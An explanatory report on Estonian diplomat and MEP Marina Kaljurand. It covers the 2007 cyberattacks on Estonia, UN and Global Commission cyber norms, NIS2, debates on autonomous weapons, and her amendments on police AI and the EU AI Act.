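# Marina Kaljurand on AI, cybersecurity and military AI in the European Parliament

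## Who is Marina Kaljurand, and what rules for cyberspace did she work on before entering Parliament?

Marina Kaljurand (born 1962) is an Estonian lawyer, diplomat and Social Democrat who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. She is a vice-chair of LIBE, Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs, which handles much of the EU's legislation on privacy and policing. In 2026 she is one of two members drafting Parliament's position on the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend EU data and privacy law. Before entering Parliament, she spent more than two decades in the Estonian foreign service. From 2014 she helped write cyber norms, which are voluntary rules on how states, and sometimes others, should behave in cyberspace.

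Kaljurand studied law in Tartu and joined the foreign ministry in 1991, the year Estonia regained its independence. She specialised in treaties and, according to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's short biography, *Marina Kaljurand*, took part in the talks on the withdrawal of Russian troops, on the border with Russia, and on Estonia's entry into the EU and the OECD. She was ambassador in Moscow during the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, went to Washington as ambassador in 2011, and became foreign minister in July 2015 without belonging to a party. She told Naylor (2015), in *Estonian Foreign Minister Cautious but Calm on Relations With Russia*, that she knew more about foreign policy than the average politician and was still learning how to be a member of a government. She left office in 2016 to run for president, lost, and returned to the ministry as an adviser on cybersecurity.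 She joined the Social Democrats in June 2018, won a seat in the Estonian parliament in March 2019, and gave it up that July to enter the European Parliament. She has also held UN and Red Cross advisory posts on disarmament and digital cooperation.

Published dates for Kaljurand's Moscow posting conflict. The author's note in *Neighbors and Principles* (Kaljurand, 2017) gives 2007–2011, although the article itself opens with her arrival in 2005. A curriculum vitae that the Estonian embassy in Washington issued in 2011, which appeared in Vaba Eesti Sõna's *New Estonian Ambassador To The United States Presents Her Credentials* (2011), gives 2005–2008. The embassy's dates are more trustworthy because they match her own account of when she arrived, and the curriculum vitae lists her as an undersecretary back in Tallinn from 2008.

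### The 2007 attacks

In April 2007 the Estonian authorities moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery, and riots broke out in the city. In Moscow, members of the pro-Kremlin youth group Nashi besieged the Estonian embassy, and posters went up around the city centre calling Kaljurand the wanted ambassador of a fascist country. In ERR News' *Under siege*, she blamed the Kremlin, arguing that a group of young people cannot blockade an embassy without official support and that the Russian authorities could have ended the siege within minutes.

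The cyberattack ran alongside all this for about three weeks. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, lists the targets: government and parliamentary portals, ministries, news outlets, internet providers, major banks and small businesses. The attackers mostly used distributed denial of service (DDoS), sending a website so many requests from so many computers that it could no longer answer its real users. This can stop a service without breaking or stealing anything. The disruption was serious for Estonia, which had already moved much of its banking and government online. In PRISM's *An Interview with Marina Kaljurand, former Minister of Foreign Affairs of Estonia* (2017), she called the attacks primitive by later standards. She said they killed nobody and destroyed nothing, but badly disrupted daily life, mainly through the banks.

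Most of the malicious traffic was of Russian-language origin and showed signs of a political motive, according to NATO StratCom COE. The Russian government denied involvement. PortSwigger's *Estonia's former Foreign Minister Marina Kaljurand delivers Black Hat keynote* recounts how Kaljurand later told a security conference in London that she had two tasks as ambassador. She had to learn in fifteen minutes what DDoS meant, so that she could explain it to others, and she had to find a way to cooperate with Russia, which she failed to do. Estonia found one way to retaliate, by putting the people it had identified as participants on the Schengen area's blacklist, which barred them from 26 European countries. She doubted that anyone in Tallinn had understood at the time how powerful this tool was.

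She told PRISM that Estonia had learned three lessons. First, a country needs laws and plans that settle in advance who does what, and by when. Second, it needs what she called an all-nation approach, because companies run so much of the network. Private IT experts had volunteered from the first days of the attack, and a year later they formed a volunteer Cyber Defence League whose members hold security clearances. Third, a state cannot protect itself without agreements with other states, because cyberspace has no borders. Her work over the following decade grew out of the third lesson.

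Kaljurand said that a country that relies heavily on digital services is more exposed but also quicker to notice problems. As an example, she cited a flaw that researchers found in 2017 in the chips of Estonian identity cards. The manufacturer had sold the same chips to many other countries, but she said none of them reported a problem because none used the cards as heavily.

### The UN expert group and its norms

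The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (UN GGE) on information security is a small body that the General Assembly has convened several times since 2004. Each participating state sends an expert, and the group adopts a report only if all the experts agree. Kaljurand was Estonia's expert in the 2014–2015 round, which produced a report, and in the 2016–2017 round, which ended without agreement.

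Twenty states took part in the first, among them the United States, Russia and China. An earlier group had agreed in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015) added eleven norms of state behaviour. These are some of them:

- A state should not damage another's critical infrastructure, meaning the systems on which public services depend, or knowingly support others who do.
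- It should leave other states' computer emergency response teams alone, and should not use its own teams to attack anyone. The idea resembles the protection that the laws of war give to medics.
- It should not knowingly let its territory serve as a base for wrongful acts, and it should respond to appropriate requests for help when an attack on another state's critical infrastructure comes from its soil. This is close to the help that Estonia had failed to get from Russia in 2007.
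- It should encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and share what it knows about remedies.

The infrastructure norm covers only activity that already breaches a state's obligations under international law, and the report adds that norms do not restrict anything otherwise lawful. A government that considers its operation legal can therefore say that it has broken no norm. The text does give other states a public list of targets against which to judge conduct. The report also gained some political weight when the General Assembly agreed by consensus that states should be guided by it, as a later draft from the United Nations (2021) records.

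None of the eleven norms mentions banks, although Kaljurand told Joseph Marks, a journalist at the technology news site Nextgov, that Estonia had proposed a separate norm against attacking financial systems. She thought every government should want one, since finance is the backbone of any economy, and she noted that Russia had once argued for the idea and that China did not oppose it.

The 2015 report reached agreement on the law by being vague. It notes the "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law", which refers to the UN Charter's right of self-defence without using the term. It also lists the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without saying that they come from the law of war. *Back to Square One?*, an analysis from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), credits part of the success of 2015 to this veiled wording.

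The next group, with 25 members, tried to state the same points explicitly and ended on 23 June 2017 without a report. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) identifies three points in dispute: self-defence, the right under Article 51 of the UN Charter to use force against an armed attack; countermeasures, otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take against another state that has wronged it; and international humanitarian law, the law of war, which among other things protects civilians. Cuba objected to the proposed text, and Russia and China reportedly did too.

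The Cuban expert argued that writing these rights into the report would legitimise cyberwar and set the threshold for armed conflict too low. Andrey Krutskikh, the Russian expert, said that states should not claim a right to hit back before they had reliable means of showing who had attacked them. His point has some merit, since the 2015 report had itself warned that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to hold its government responsible. The American expert replied in *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* (Markoff, 2017) that the law limits the victim's response as well as permitting it, so leaving the law out would not make states more peaceful. She concluded that the states that objected wanted to act in cyberspace without any constraint.

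Kaljurand blamed the failure on ideology. Three months before the talks collapsed, she told Marks that the group could not settle questions that governments had not settled elsewhere. She said some states see information technology as a benefit, while others see it as a threat to their authority. After the collapse, she said the underlying dispute was about sovereignty. She argued that some governments treat theirs as absolute, although a state that signs treaties has already given some of it up.

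Her version needs two small corrections. She said that the experts had made progress on everything except international law, but the group's chair, according to the United Nations record of a later committee meeting, also described deep divisions over recommendations for future work. The sceptics were also not the only ones to refuse. Markoff found the last draft too weak on the law and preferred to have no report. This does not fit well with one of the two explanations in CFR's *The Year in Review*, that the experts had settled about 95 per cent of the text and Cuba blocked a deal at the last minute. The other explanation, that the positions were irreconcilable from the start, is closer to Kaljurand's own.

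She expected a cooling-off period and thought agreement on the law would come first among like-minded states and in bodies such as the EU and NATO. The General Assembly did convene another expert group, which began work in 2019.

### The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace

By the time the UN talks broke down, Kaljurand was already leading the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which began work at the Munich Security Conference in February 2017. The Dutch government and two think tanks, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) and the EastWest Institute, set it up, with Microsoft and the Internet Society as principal supporters, according to the HCSS launch statement (2017). Its more than two dozen members included Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, the political scientist Joseph Nye, and Jeff Moss, who founded the DefCon hacker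 conference.

Marks reported that none of the members was a serving government official, which Kaljurand saw as the commission's advantage. The recommendations of the UN GGE carry weight because governments write them, but disputes between those governments often block the work. Former officials, engineers, academics and company staff could explore ideas more freely and look further ahead. She added that the commission would have finished its job only when governments took up its proposals, so it had to keep talking to them throughout.

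In practice, the commission was not fully separate from government. Until June 2017, Kaljurand chaired it while also serving as Estonia's expert in the UN GGE. Microsoft helped to support the commission and was also one of the companies to which some of its norms would apply. Kaljurand cited Microsoft to Marks as the model of a firm that took norms seriously.

She gave up the chair in March 2019, after her election to the Estonian parliament, and stayed on as an ordinary commissioner. Chertoff and his co-chair Latha Reddy, a former Indian deputy national security adviser, led the commission to its final report that November. The norms are therefore a collective text, and no single one of them is hers. Digital Watch's *Advancing cyberstability* (2019) sets out all eight:

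1. Do not damage the public core of the internet.
2. Do not disrupt the technical infrastructure of elections and referendums.
3. Do not tamper with products and services in ways that could harm the stability of cyberspace.
4. Do not take over the public's devices for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.
5. States should have a transparent procedure for deciding when to disclose security flaws that they discover.
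6. Developers should keep significant flaws out of their products, fix those that appear later, and share information about them.
7. States should ensure basic cyber hygiene, the everyday precautions that stop most simple attacks.
8. Private actors should not mount offensive cyber operations, and states should prevent them from doing so.

The first norm, on the internet's public core, spread most widely. The commission issued it separately, at a conference in Delhi in November 2017. The public core is the shared infrastructure on which the whole internet depends. The working definition includes the routing that moves data between networks, the naming system that turns a web address into a number, the cryptography that lets a browser check a site's identity, and the physical cables. The limits of the definition are unsettled. In CircleID's *Advancing Cyberstability*, Wolfgang Kleinwächter,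 a commissioner, also includes software and data centres, which would bring in a good deal of ordinary commercial property.

The norm asks states and everyone else not to do anything that "intentionally and substantially damages" the general availability or integrity of this core, or knowingly allow others to do so. Flooding one bank's website, as in 2007, would fall under the UN norm on critical infrastructure instead, because the internet keeps working for everyone else. Corrupting an entire country's naming records would violate the norm, and so would a government that knowingly shelters a criminal gang while it attacks the core. An engineer's mistake would not, although Digital Watch's *IGF 2017* (2017) summarises a session where Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, pointed out that configuration errors also threaten the core. A spy agency that taps a cable without disturbing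 the traffic probably wouldn't violate the norm either.

The norm is not legally binding. But the idea entered the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration open to states and companies, in November 2018, and then the EU Cybersecurity Act, which Kleinwächter dates to May 2019. Marietje Schaake, one of the commissioners, sat in the European Parliament while it was considering the Act, but Kaljurand did not yet have a seat. Kleinwächter correctly stresses that the Act is legally binding, but this can mislead. The Act gives the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the task of helping governments and EU institutions with policies that keep the public core available and intact, but does not make attacking the core an offence.

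Such rules may not restrain a state that attacks its neighbours. *The UN GGE is dead*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), argues that rules must be binding and that someone must punish violations, and that the UN process failed on both counts. Audience members raised a similar doubt when the commission presented its final report in 2019, asking how anyone would put principles into practice in a field governed by power and interests.

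Kaljurand had answered the point in her interview with Marks. She said she was not naïve, and that nobody concludes criminal laws or treaties are worthless because people and states break them. She wanted states to declare, even one by one, that they would respect the norms, which would let other governments hold them to their word. In her London speech she described how this might work, with one state publicly naming an attacker and others backing it, as had begun to happen after Britain blamed Russia for the 2017 NotPetya attack. Her answer is fair but incomplete. A norm can make an accusation clearer and easier for allies to join, but the accusation must then have consequences for the attacker, and the UN experts had failed to agree in 2017 on what a victim may lawfully do in response.

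### How a member of the European Parliament shapes law

In July 2019 Kaljurand entered the European Parliament, which helps make binding rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU legislation. Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each take a position on a proposal, and in most fields it becomes law only when both adopt the same text.

Parliament does most of its work in committees such as LIBE. The committee responsible for a file appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiators. Where two committees share a file, each appoints one. Political groups without a rapporteur name shadow rapporteurs to follow the file and negotiate for them. Members propose amendments, the rapporteur and shadows negotiate compromises on many of them, and the committee votes. Once Parliament has a position, its negotiators meet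 the Council and the Commission in talks called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must then approve any deal. A rapporteur's first draft is therefore better evidence of her own views than the final law. For a shadow rapporteur, the best evidence is usually the amendments she signed.

Parliament can also take up a subject without waiting for a proposal. A committee then writes an own-initiative report, again with a rapporteur and shadows, and the full Parliament votes on it as a resolution. In the resolution, Parliament states its view and can press the Commission to act, but the resolution has no legal force.

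## What has she done in Parliament on cybersecurity, Russian interference and military AI?

During Kaljurand's first term, Parliament dealt with two cybersecurity laws. The NIS2 directive sets duties for companies and public bodies across the EU, and a separate regulation does much the same for the EU's own institutions. Both settle in advance who does what and by when, which was one of her lessons from 2007. The lead rapporteurs were Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, for NIS2 and Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative, for the regulation. A parliamentary tracker lists Kaljurand's name on more than a hundred amendments to each law. She signed many of them with colleagues, so the totals show that she was active on both files, but not which ideas were hers.

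### What the two laws require

NIS2 became law in December 2022 and replaced a weaker directive from 2016. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. They have to back up their systems, plan for a crisis, control who has access and check the security of their suppliers. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. For the most important organisations, each country's maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

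When an organisation suffers a serious incident, such as criminals locking a hospital's patient records, it must warn the national authorities within 24 hours of noticing, give a fuller account within 72 hours, and normally send a final report a month after that. The Commission has since proposed a single channel for these reports in the Digital Omnibus.

When Parliament debated cyber defence in October 2021, the Irish member Barry Andrews described the problem that duties of this kind address. He said that for bodies such as the Irish health service, repairing the damage from an attack had cost much less than adequate protection would have. Such an organisation saves money by staying vulnerable, while its patients or customers bear much of the harm.

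NIS2 also took up some of the norms recommended by the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. It requires every EU government to adopt a national cybersecurity strategy that covers the responsible disclosure of security flaws and the public core of the internet, including undersea cables where relevant. The EU had already written the public core into its Cybersecurity Act before Kaljurand entered Parliament, so the presence of these norms in NIS2 does not show that she put them there.

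The EU's own institutions needed a separate law because member states carry out a directive through national legislation, which does not govern bodies like the Commission or Parliament. In March 2022 the European Court of Auditors reported that these bodies were devoting too few resources to cybersecurity and asked for common binding rules, according to Mangin in *MEPs concerned about EU institutions’ lack of preparedness for cyber threats*. The Commission had proposed a regulation a week earlier, which became law in December 2023. Each institution and agency must set up a system for managing cyber risks, assess it at least every two years, and report serious incidents to CERT-EU, the response team that the institutions share, on the same 24-hour and 72-hour timetable. A joint board supervises compliance and can issue warnings and recommend audits. It cannot impose fines, so EU institutions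 face weaker penalties than power companies do.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made cybersecurity more urgent. On 3 May, Kaljurand took part in a debate on whether the EU was ready for cyberattacks. Agence Europe's *Several MEPs stress need for swift adoption of ‘NIS2’ directive* reports that Margaritis Schinas, a vice-president of the Commission, assured members that the EU had the tools to respond to a large-scale attack. Several members still pressed for NIS2 to pass quickly, and negotiators reached a deal ten days later.

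### Cyber defence and NATO

Kaljurand set out her priorities on 5 October 2021, when Parliament debated an own-initiative report on cyber defence by Urmas Paet, another Estonian. The European Parliament's transcript, *Stanje zmogljivosti kibernetske obrambe EU* (2021), records her short speech in Estonian. She wanted member states to do their homework, because the EU is only as secure as its weakest link. She wanted cooperation between the EU and NATO to finally start working, from exchanging information to joint exercises. She also wanted the EU and like-minded countries to keep taking the lead on how international law applies in cyberspace. She said this would be hard because states are ideologically divided, but that security also depends on legal clarity and on identifying attackers and holding them responsible.

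The weakest-link argument fits some attacks better than others. NotPetya began in Ukrainian accounting software in 2017 and spread to companies across the world, so one poorly protected supplier put many others at risk. In a DDoS attack like the one on Estonia, a well-defended country can stay online even if its neighbour cannot, although the hijacked computers sending the traffic may be anywhere.

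As foreign minister in April 2016, Kaljurand called for closer cybersecurity cooperation between the EU and NATO at a seminar in the European Parliament, according to *Foreign Minister Kaljurand* (2016). More than five years later, she was still asking for that cooperation to start working. Paet said one of the big obstacles was a lack of trust between member states. Manu Pineda, a Spanish member of the Left group, went further. He said the US National Security Agency had spied on the German government with Denmark's help, and concluded that Europe's main enemies were inside NATO. Few of the other speakers accepted that conclusion, but a government that suspects its allies of spying on it has good reason to withhold some of what it knows, and joint exercises will not change that.

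The European Parliament's press release, *MEPs demand common EU cyber defensive capabilities*, lists the resulting resolution's main demands, including a joint cyber unit to share information, joint responses to attacks, and sanctions against hostile actors. It also describes China, Russia and North Korea as systematically aggressive.

### Russian interference

On 17 September 2019, two months after taking her seat, Kaljurand spoke in a debate on foreign interference in elections (European Parliament, *Foreign electoral interference and disinformation in national and European democratic processes*, 2019). She focused on attacks on the technical infrastructure of elections, which she called "attempts to hack democracy". She asked for strong national measures, cooperation within the EU and beyond it, and a clear warning to offenders that "appropriate measures will be taken". Her position is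 close to the Global Commission's norm on elections, and she was still a member of the commission at the time.

She based her case on the UN Charter's principle of non-interference. That argument is strongest for the attacks she singled out. International lawyers generally hold that one state unlawfully intervenes in another's affairs only if it uses coercion. Changing a vote count or wiping the electoral register takes a choice away from a country in a way that a false story on Facebook may not.

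Concentrating on infrastructure also avoids an argument about free speech that ran through the debate, because people on both sides can agree that outsiders should keep out of the computers that count votes. Several members on the right feared that the EU would create an Orwellian ministry of truth. Julian King, the commissioner responsible for security, replied that the Commission's voluntary code for online platforms was meant only to let people see who was paying for political claims and whether a human or a machine was spreading them, not to judge whether the claims were true.

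But protecting those computers would have done little about the disinformation King described. He said there had been plenty of it, but no large, coordinated attack on the European elections that year. In Germany, about 80,000 suspicious accounts had helped inflate the Facebook activity around one party. Detected pro-Kremlin disinformation had doubled in a year. Clare Daly, an Irish member of the left-wing group, objected that politicians were using Russia to excuse their own defeats, and that lobbyists and newspaper owners interfered in democracy far more. Her complaint about domestic influence is reasonable, but it is no reason to leave foreign operations alone.

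Kaljurand did not say which measures would be appropriate. The EU already had one available, a sanctions system for cyberattacks that it had set up in May 2019, with travel bans and asset freezes. It first used the system in July 2020, against people and organisations in Russia, China and North Korea. The system resembles the Schengen blacklist that Estonia had used after 2007.

In the same 2019 debate, her group proposed a special committee on foreign interference. Sven Mikser, another Estonian Social Democrat, spoke in favour of it, but Kaljurand did not mention it in her speech. She became a substitute member when the committee began work in September 2020 and held the same position on its successor until August 2023. A substitute can take part in meetings but votes only when a full member from her group is absent. Agence Europe reported that on 1 June 2023 Parliament voted 469 to 71,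 with 75 abstentions, to adopt the second committee's report, which called for a coordinated EU strategy against covert foreign influence. The report is the work of the whole committee, so it is weak evidence of her own priorities.

She often spoke on the subject in plenary. Parltrack's *51 Plenary speeches of Marina KALJURAND* includes debates on Covid-19 disinformation in June 2020, the Pegasus spyware scandal, the propaganda of "Putin's European cronies", and allegations of Russian interference in the EU's democratic processes. Almost half of the listed debates concern Russia, Ukraine, Georgia, Armenia or Azerbaijan.

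### Lethal autonomous weapons

Kaljurand does not seem to have focused on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without meaningful human control. None of the debates on Parltrack's list is about them. In the October 2021 debate on cyber defence, Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the Greens, raised the need for a common EU position on such weapons. Kaljurand spoke later in the debate but did not address it. She may have discussed these weapons in committee or outside Parliament, but the clearest statements on them come from bodies she belonged to.

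One of these was the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of about twenty people led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. Its 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, says "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." This is part of a recommendation on AI in general, which also says that people should be able to explain AI systems' decisions and answer for their use. It would cover a weapon, but also, for example, a hospital system that decided by itself which patient got the last ventilator. Kaljurand was a member of the panel, but the report does not show who proposed the sentence or how any member would apply it to a particular weapon.

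She has also sat on the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters and on an International Committee of the Red Cross advisory board on digital threats in armed conflict. These posts gave her a reason to follow the subject, but they are not evidence of where she stands on a ban.

In 2018, before Kaljurand joined, the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* called for human control over the selection and attack of targets. It passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. In January 2021 Parliament passed a much broader resolution on AI and international law, by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions, according to Parltrack. It called for a ban on "killer robots" and an EU-wide strategy against them. It also said people should be able to correct, halt or disable any military AI system, and to identify the person responsible for a decision.

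The 2021 text is unclear about which weapons Parliament wanted to ban. In 2018 Parliament had defined lethal autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control. In 2021 it called for a ban on them but also accepted their use as a last resort under strict human control, although weapons under such control would not be autonomous by the 2018 definition. Parliament was probably using the term more broadly in 2021 and wanted to prohibit only weapons with no human in the decision. Janes, a defence publication, understood the committee's version as a ban on any "human-out-of-the-loop" arrangement.

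A difficult case would be a drone that chooses its own targets while an operator watching a screen has ten seconds to stop each attack. The operator can halt it, as the resolution requires. But the committee had also said that humans must decide between life and death, and it is doubtful that an operator who just lets the ten seconds pass has decided anything.

The vote was much closer than in 2018, but the 274 members who voted against the resolution did not necessarily support lethal autonomous weapons. The resolution also dealt with facial recognition, social scoring, courts, health care and transport, and its rapporteur, Gilles Lebreton, came from the far-right Identity and Democracy group. The totals do not show how Kaljurand voted, and she had no formal role on the file. Marcos Ros Sempere was her group's shadow rapporteur, and Juozas Olekas followed the foreign affairs committee's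 opinion for the group.

### Military AI outside the AI Act

The resolution had no legal force. While it was in committee, one amendment proposed treating all AI in European security and defence policy as high-risk, the category that the AI Act later used for systems that must meet duties such as risk management and human oversight. The AI Act, a binding law that Parliament adopted in 2024, instead excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The Act's stated reasons are that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating weapons.

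The exclusion depends on what a system is used for. The Act does not apply when an army buys software to recognise vehicles in drone footage, but it does apply if a police force later uses the same software, which must then meet any duties the Act sets for that use.

The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research from the EU budget. Since 2021, a binding rule has barred it from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. Parliament had asked for a rule of this kind in 2018. Member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.

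### The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban mainly argue that it would restrain only the states that obey it. Another amendment to the 2021 resolution warned that authoritarian states would ignore the EU's approach and seek a military advantage in AI. The reluctance extends beyond authoritarian states. Forces News' *EU Wants To Ban ‘Killer Robots' On Battlefield* reported in 2018 that the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea had reservations about a ban because they thought the weapons could become valuable.

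An enemy can stop a drone by jamming its radio link to the operator, unless the drone can operate without one. UN investigators reported in 2021 that the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone, had been used in Libya and could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", according to the European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025).

Supporters of a ban reply that military usefulness does not settle the matter. Bodil Valero, a Green member, told Parliament in 2018 that humans should never give machines the power over life and death. There is also a legal reason for a ban, because the laws of war work by holding people responsible, and if nobody chose the target it may be hard to say who committed the crime. Parliament also warned in its 2018 resolution that bad code or a cyberattack could make such a weapon malfunction.

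These are good reasons to want a ban, but they do not show that one would work. It is much harder to check whether a drone waits for its operator's approval than to inspect for a stockpile of chemical weapons, because a software update can change the drone's behavior overnight. Kaljurand's comparison of cyber norms with criminal law would partly answer this objection too, although she was talking about cyberspace.

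*Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (EEAS, 2018) set out the EU's position that humans must decide on the use of lethal force and that autonomous weapons should be discussed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The treaty's expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the review conference in November 2026, without deciding in advance whether the agreement would be binding. The group needs consensus, as the UN GGE did when Kaljurand sat on it. No treaty yet specifically bans lethal autonomous weapons.

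## What limits did she seek on facial recognition, police AI and other high-risk systems?

Kaljurand's first detailed proposals on AI were amendments to LIBE's own-initiative report on its use by police and courts. Parliament adopted the report as a resolution in October 2021. Both rapporteurs, first Tudor Ciuhodaru of Romania and then Petar Vitanov of Bulgaria, belonged to her group. Parltrack's *18 Amendments of Marina KALJURAND related to 2020/2016(INI)* lists her committee amendments, not all of which she wrote alone. Two also appear in Parltrack's *24 Amendments of Tudor CIUHODARU related to 2020/2016(INI)*, and Vitanov's name is on at least one of them.

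### The 2021 resolution on police AI

Some of her ideas appear almost word for word in the final text, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). She wanted every AI system to have an "ultimate safety valve", a design that always lets a human operator shut it down. The final text contains the same demand, with "guarantee" in place of "safety valve".

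An off switch is useful only if the operator notices that something is wrong. One of her amendments warned that people had come to trust AI tools too much because they seem objective and scientific, and that officials lacked the confidence and knowledge to overrule them. Another said that an accountable human must always make the final decision. That requirement does little if officials simply defer to the software. If software flags a driver as a wanted man and an officer arrests him only because of the flag, an accountable human has made the decision without exercising any judgement.

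Parliament kept both points but revised them. It turned her description of what officials already did into a warning about what could happen, and added discrimination to the list of possible errors. It also replaced "final decision" with any decision that has a legal or similar effect, which is an improvement because someone could read "final decision" as covering a conviction but not an arrest.

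She also wanted police forces to buy only software whose algorithms and logic they could inspect, which would have ruled out products whose workings vendors keep secret. Parliament extended this access to the courts and independent auditors, which matters because a police force that has bought a tool and relies on it is not the best judge of whether it works.

Two of her amendments look more original than they probably were, because Parltrack runs deleted and inserted words together. One called for a ban on applications that would lead to mass surveillance, but part of the change was to replace "importance" with "imperative need", so the draft had already stressed preventing such surveillance. The other called for a compulsory fundamental rights impact assessment, a check of whose rights a system could harm, before police or courts use any AI system, which the draft seems to have asked for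 already. Her clearest addition was a reminder that EU law separately requires a data protection assessment for risky uses of personal data. For a camera network, that assessment would cover matters such as how long the police keep the footage, while the broader fundamental rights assessment would also consider whether the cameras might discourage people from joining a protest.

Parliament kept the impact assessment and asked the authorities to involve civil society and publish the results where possible. It also called for a ban on using applications that "could" lead to mass surveillance, where Kaljurand had written "would". The adopted wording is much broader and harder to apply, because almost any city's camera network could lead to mass surveillance if someone added facial recognition.

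Her amendment on facial recognition would have paused its use in specific police operations, such as searching a crowd for a named suspect, until the technology respected fundamental rights, its results did not discriminate, and the public trusted that it was necessary and proportionate. It would have banned all other facial recognition in public, such as a supermarket scanning its customers for known shoplifters.

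Parliament's resolution, which concerned only policing and the courts, kept the pause but exempted the identification of crime victims. It required empirical evidence of necessity and proportionality, instead of public trust, before the pause could end. This is a better test because people can trust a system that does not work. Parliament also called for a ban on police use of private face databases such as that of Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion pictures from social networks and elsewhere online.

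In her 18 amendments, Kaljurand did not call for an end to predictive policing, the use of past data to forecast crimes or offenders. Parliament, however, opposed using AI to identify people likely to commit a crime. It cited the police departments of New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had told visiting LIBE members in February 2020 that they had dropped such programmes because they were ineffective and discriminatory. It also said that switching to community policing had reduced crime in both cities, though two cities are weak evidence for that.

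The resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to Parltrack. Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* reported that members first rejected amendments from some of the centre-right European People's Party to remove the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance. The totals do not show how Kaljurand voted.

### Her amendments to the AI Act

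In June 2020, Kaljurand proposed telling another committee that ethics and law play different roles in society, and that ethical principles for AI should complement the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (Parltrack, *8 Amendments of Marina KALJURAND related to 2020/2012(INL)*). The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, gave her a chance to put limits on AI into binding law. It bans a few uses of AI, permits high-risk systems if they meet certain requirements, and leaves most other systems alone.

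Parltrack's *33 Amendments of Marina KALJURAND related to 2021/0106(COD)* dates her proposals to 13 June 2022. They were among roughly 3,000 that members tabled. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) names the signatories of three of them. She signed one with five other Social Democrats and two with seven, and Vitanov's name comes first on all three. Many of the same colleagues tabled other amendments without her, including one on the definition of remote biometric identification.

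Whenever the committees adopted a compromise text for part of the Act, the individual amendments to that part fell without a separate vote. If the final law contains an idea similar to one of hers, this shows that the idea had support, but not that her amendment put it there. The table covers six of her amendments.

| Subject | Commission's proposal (2021) | Amendment with her name (2022) | AI Act (2024) |
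|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting crime | High-risk | Ban on predictions about people, groups or places | Ban on predictions about a person based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping biometric data | No specific rule | Ban on building biometric databases by untargeted scraping | Ban, but only for facial images |
| Lie detectors | High-risk when police or migration authorities use them | Ban | High-risk when police or migration authorities use them |
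| Risk profiling of migrants | High-risk | Ban, except to identify care and support needs | High-risk |
| Court decisions | High-risk when AI assists judges | Ban on automating binding decisions | High-risk when AI assists judges |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | Duty for all users of the high-risk systems listed in an annex | Duty for public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers |

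Five of the 33 amendments removed police or migration tools from the list of high-risk systems. On their own, these deletions would have weakened the Act, but they accompanied proposed bans that would have made rules for the tools' safe use unnecessary.

The rapporteurs' draft, which leaked in April 2022, already banned predictive policing aimed at individuals, according to Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group. Kaljurand's amendment would have extended the ban to predictions about places, outlawing a map of likely burglaries even if it contained no names.

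Such a map can reinforce its own errors, because police record more offences where they patrol more and then use those records to decide where to patrol next. That risk is a good reason to audit crime maps, but a weaker reason to ban them completely. Police would still have to choose where to patrol, and a commander's hunch can have the same bias while leaving nothing for an auditor to examine.

The final Act bans software that predicts a man will commit burglary based only on his age, address and debts. If detectives have found his fingerprints at a crime scene, they may still use AI to help assess his involvement, because the fingerprints are objective facts linking him to a crime. Police may also still use software that maps where crimes are likely to happen.

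In its 2021 resolution, Parliament criticised iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested an automated lie detector on travellers in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. The system analysed 38 tiny facial movements during a webcam interview. In June 2023, Parliament backed a ban on emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education. The final AI Act kept the ban only for workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. Police may therefore use an AI lie detector on a suspect if it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

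The ban on risk profiling of migrants failed earlier, because Parliament left it out of its own position. In Amnesty International's *EU* (2023), Mher Hakobyan welcomed Parliament's vote against mass surveillance but criticised Parliament for failing to protect migrants, refugees and asylum seekers.

Kaljurand's version of the impact assessment listed ten items, from the people a system might harm to its energy use. Users would have had to consult groups such as equality bodies and consumer agencies, give them six weeks to respond, publish the results, and repeat the process for each new deployment. They could not have used a system if they found no way to reduce its risks.

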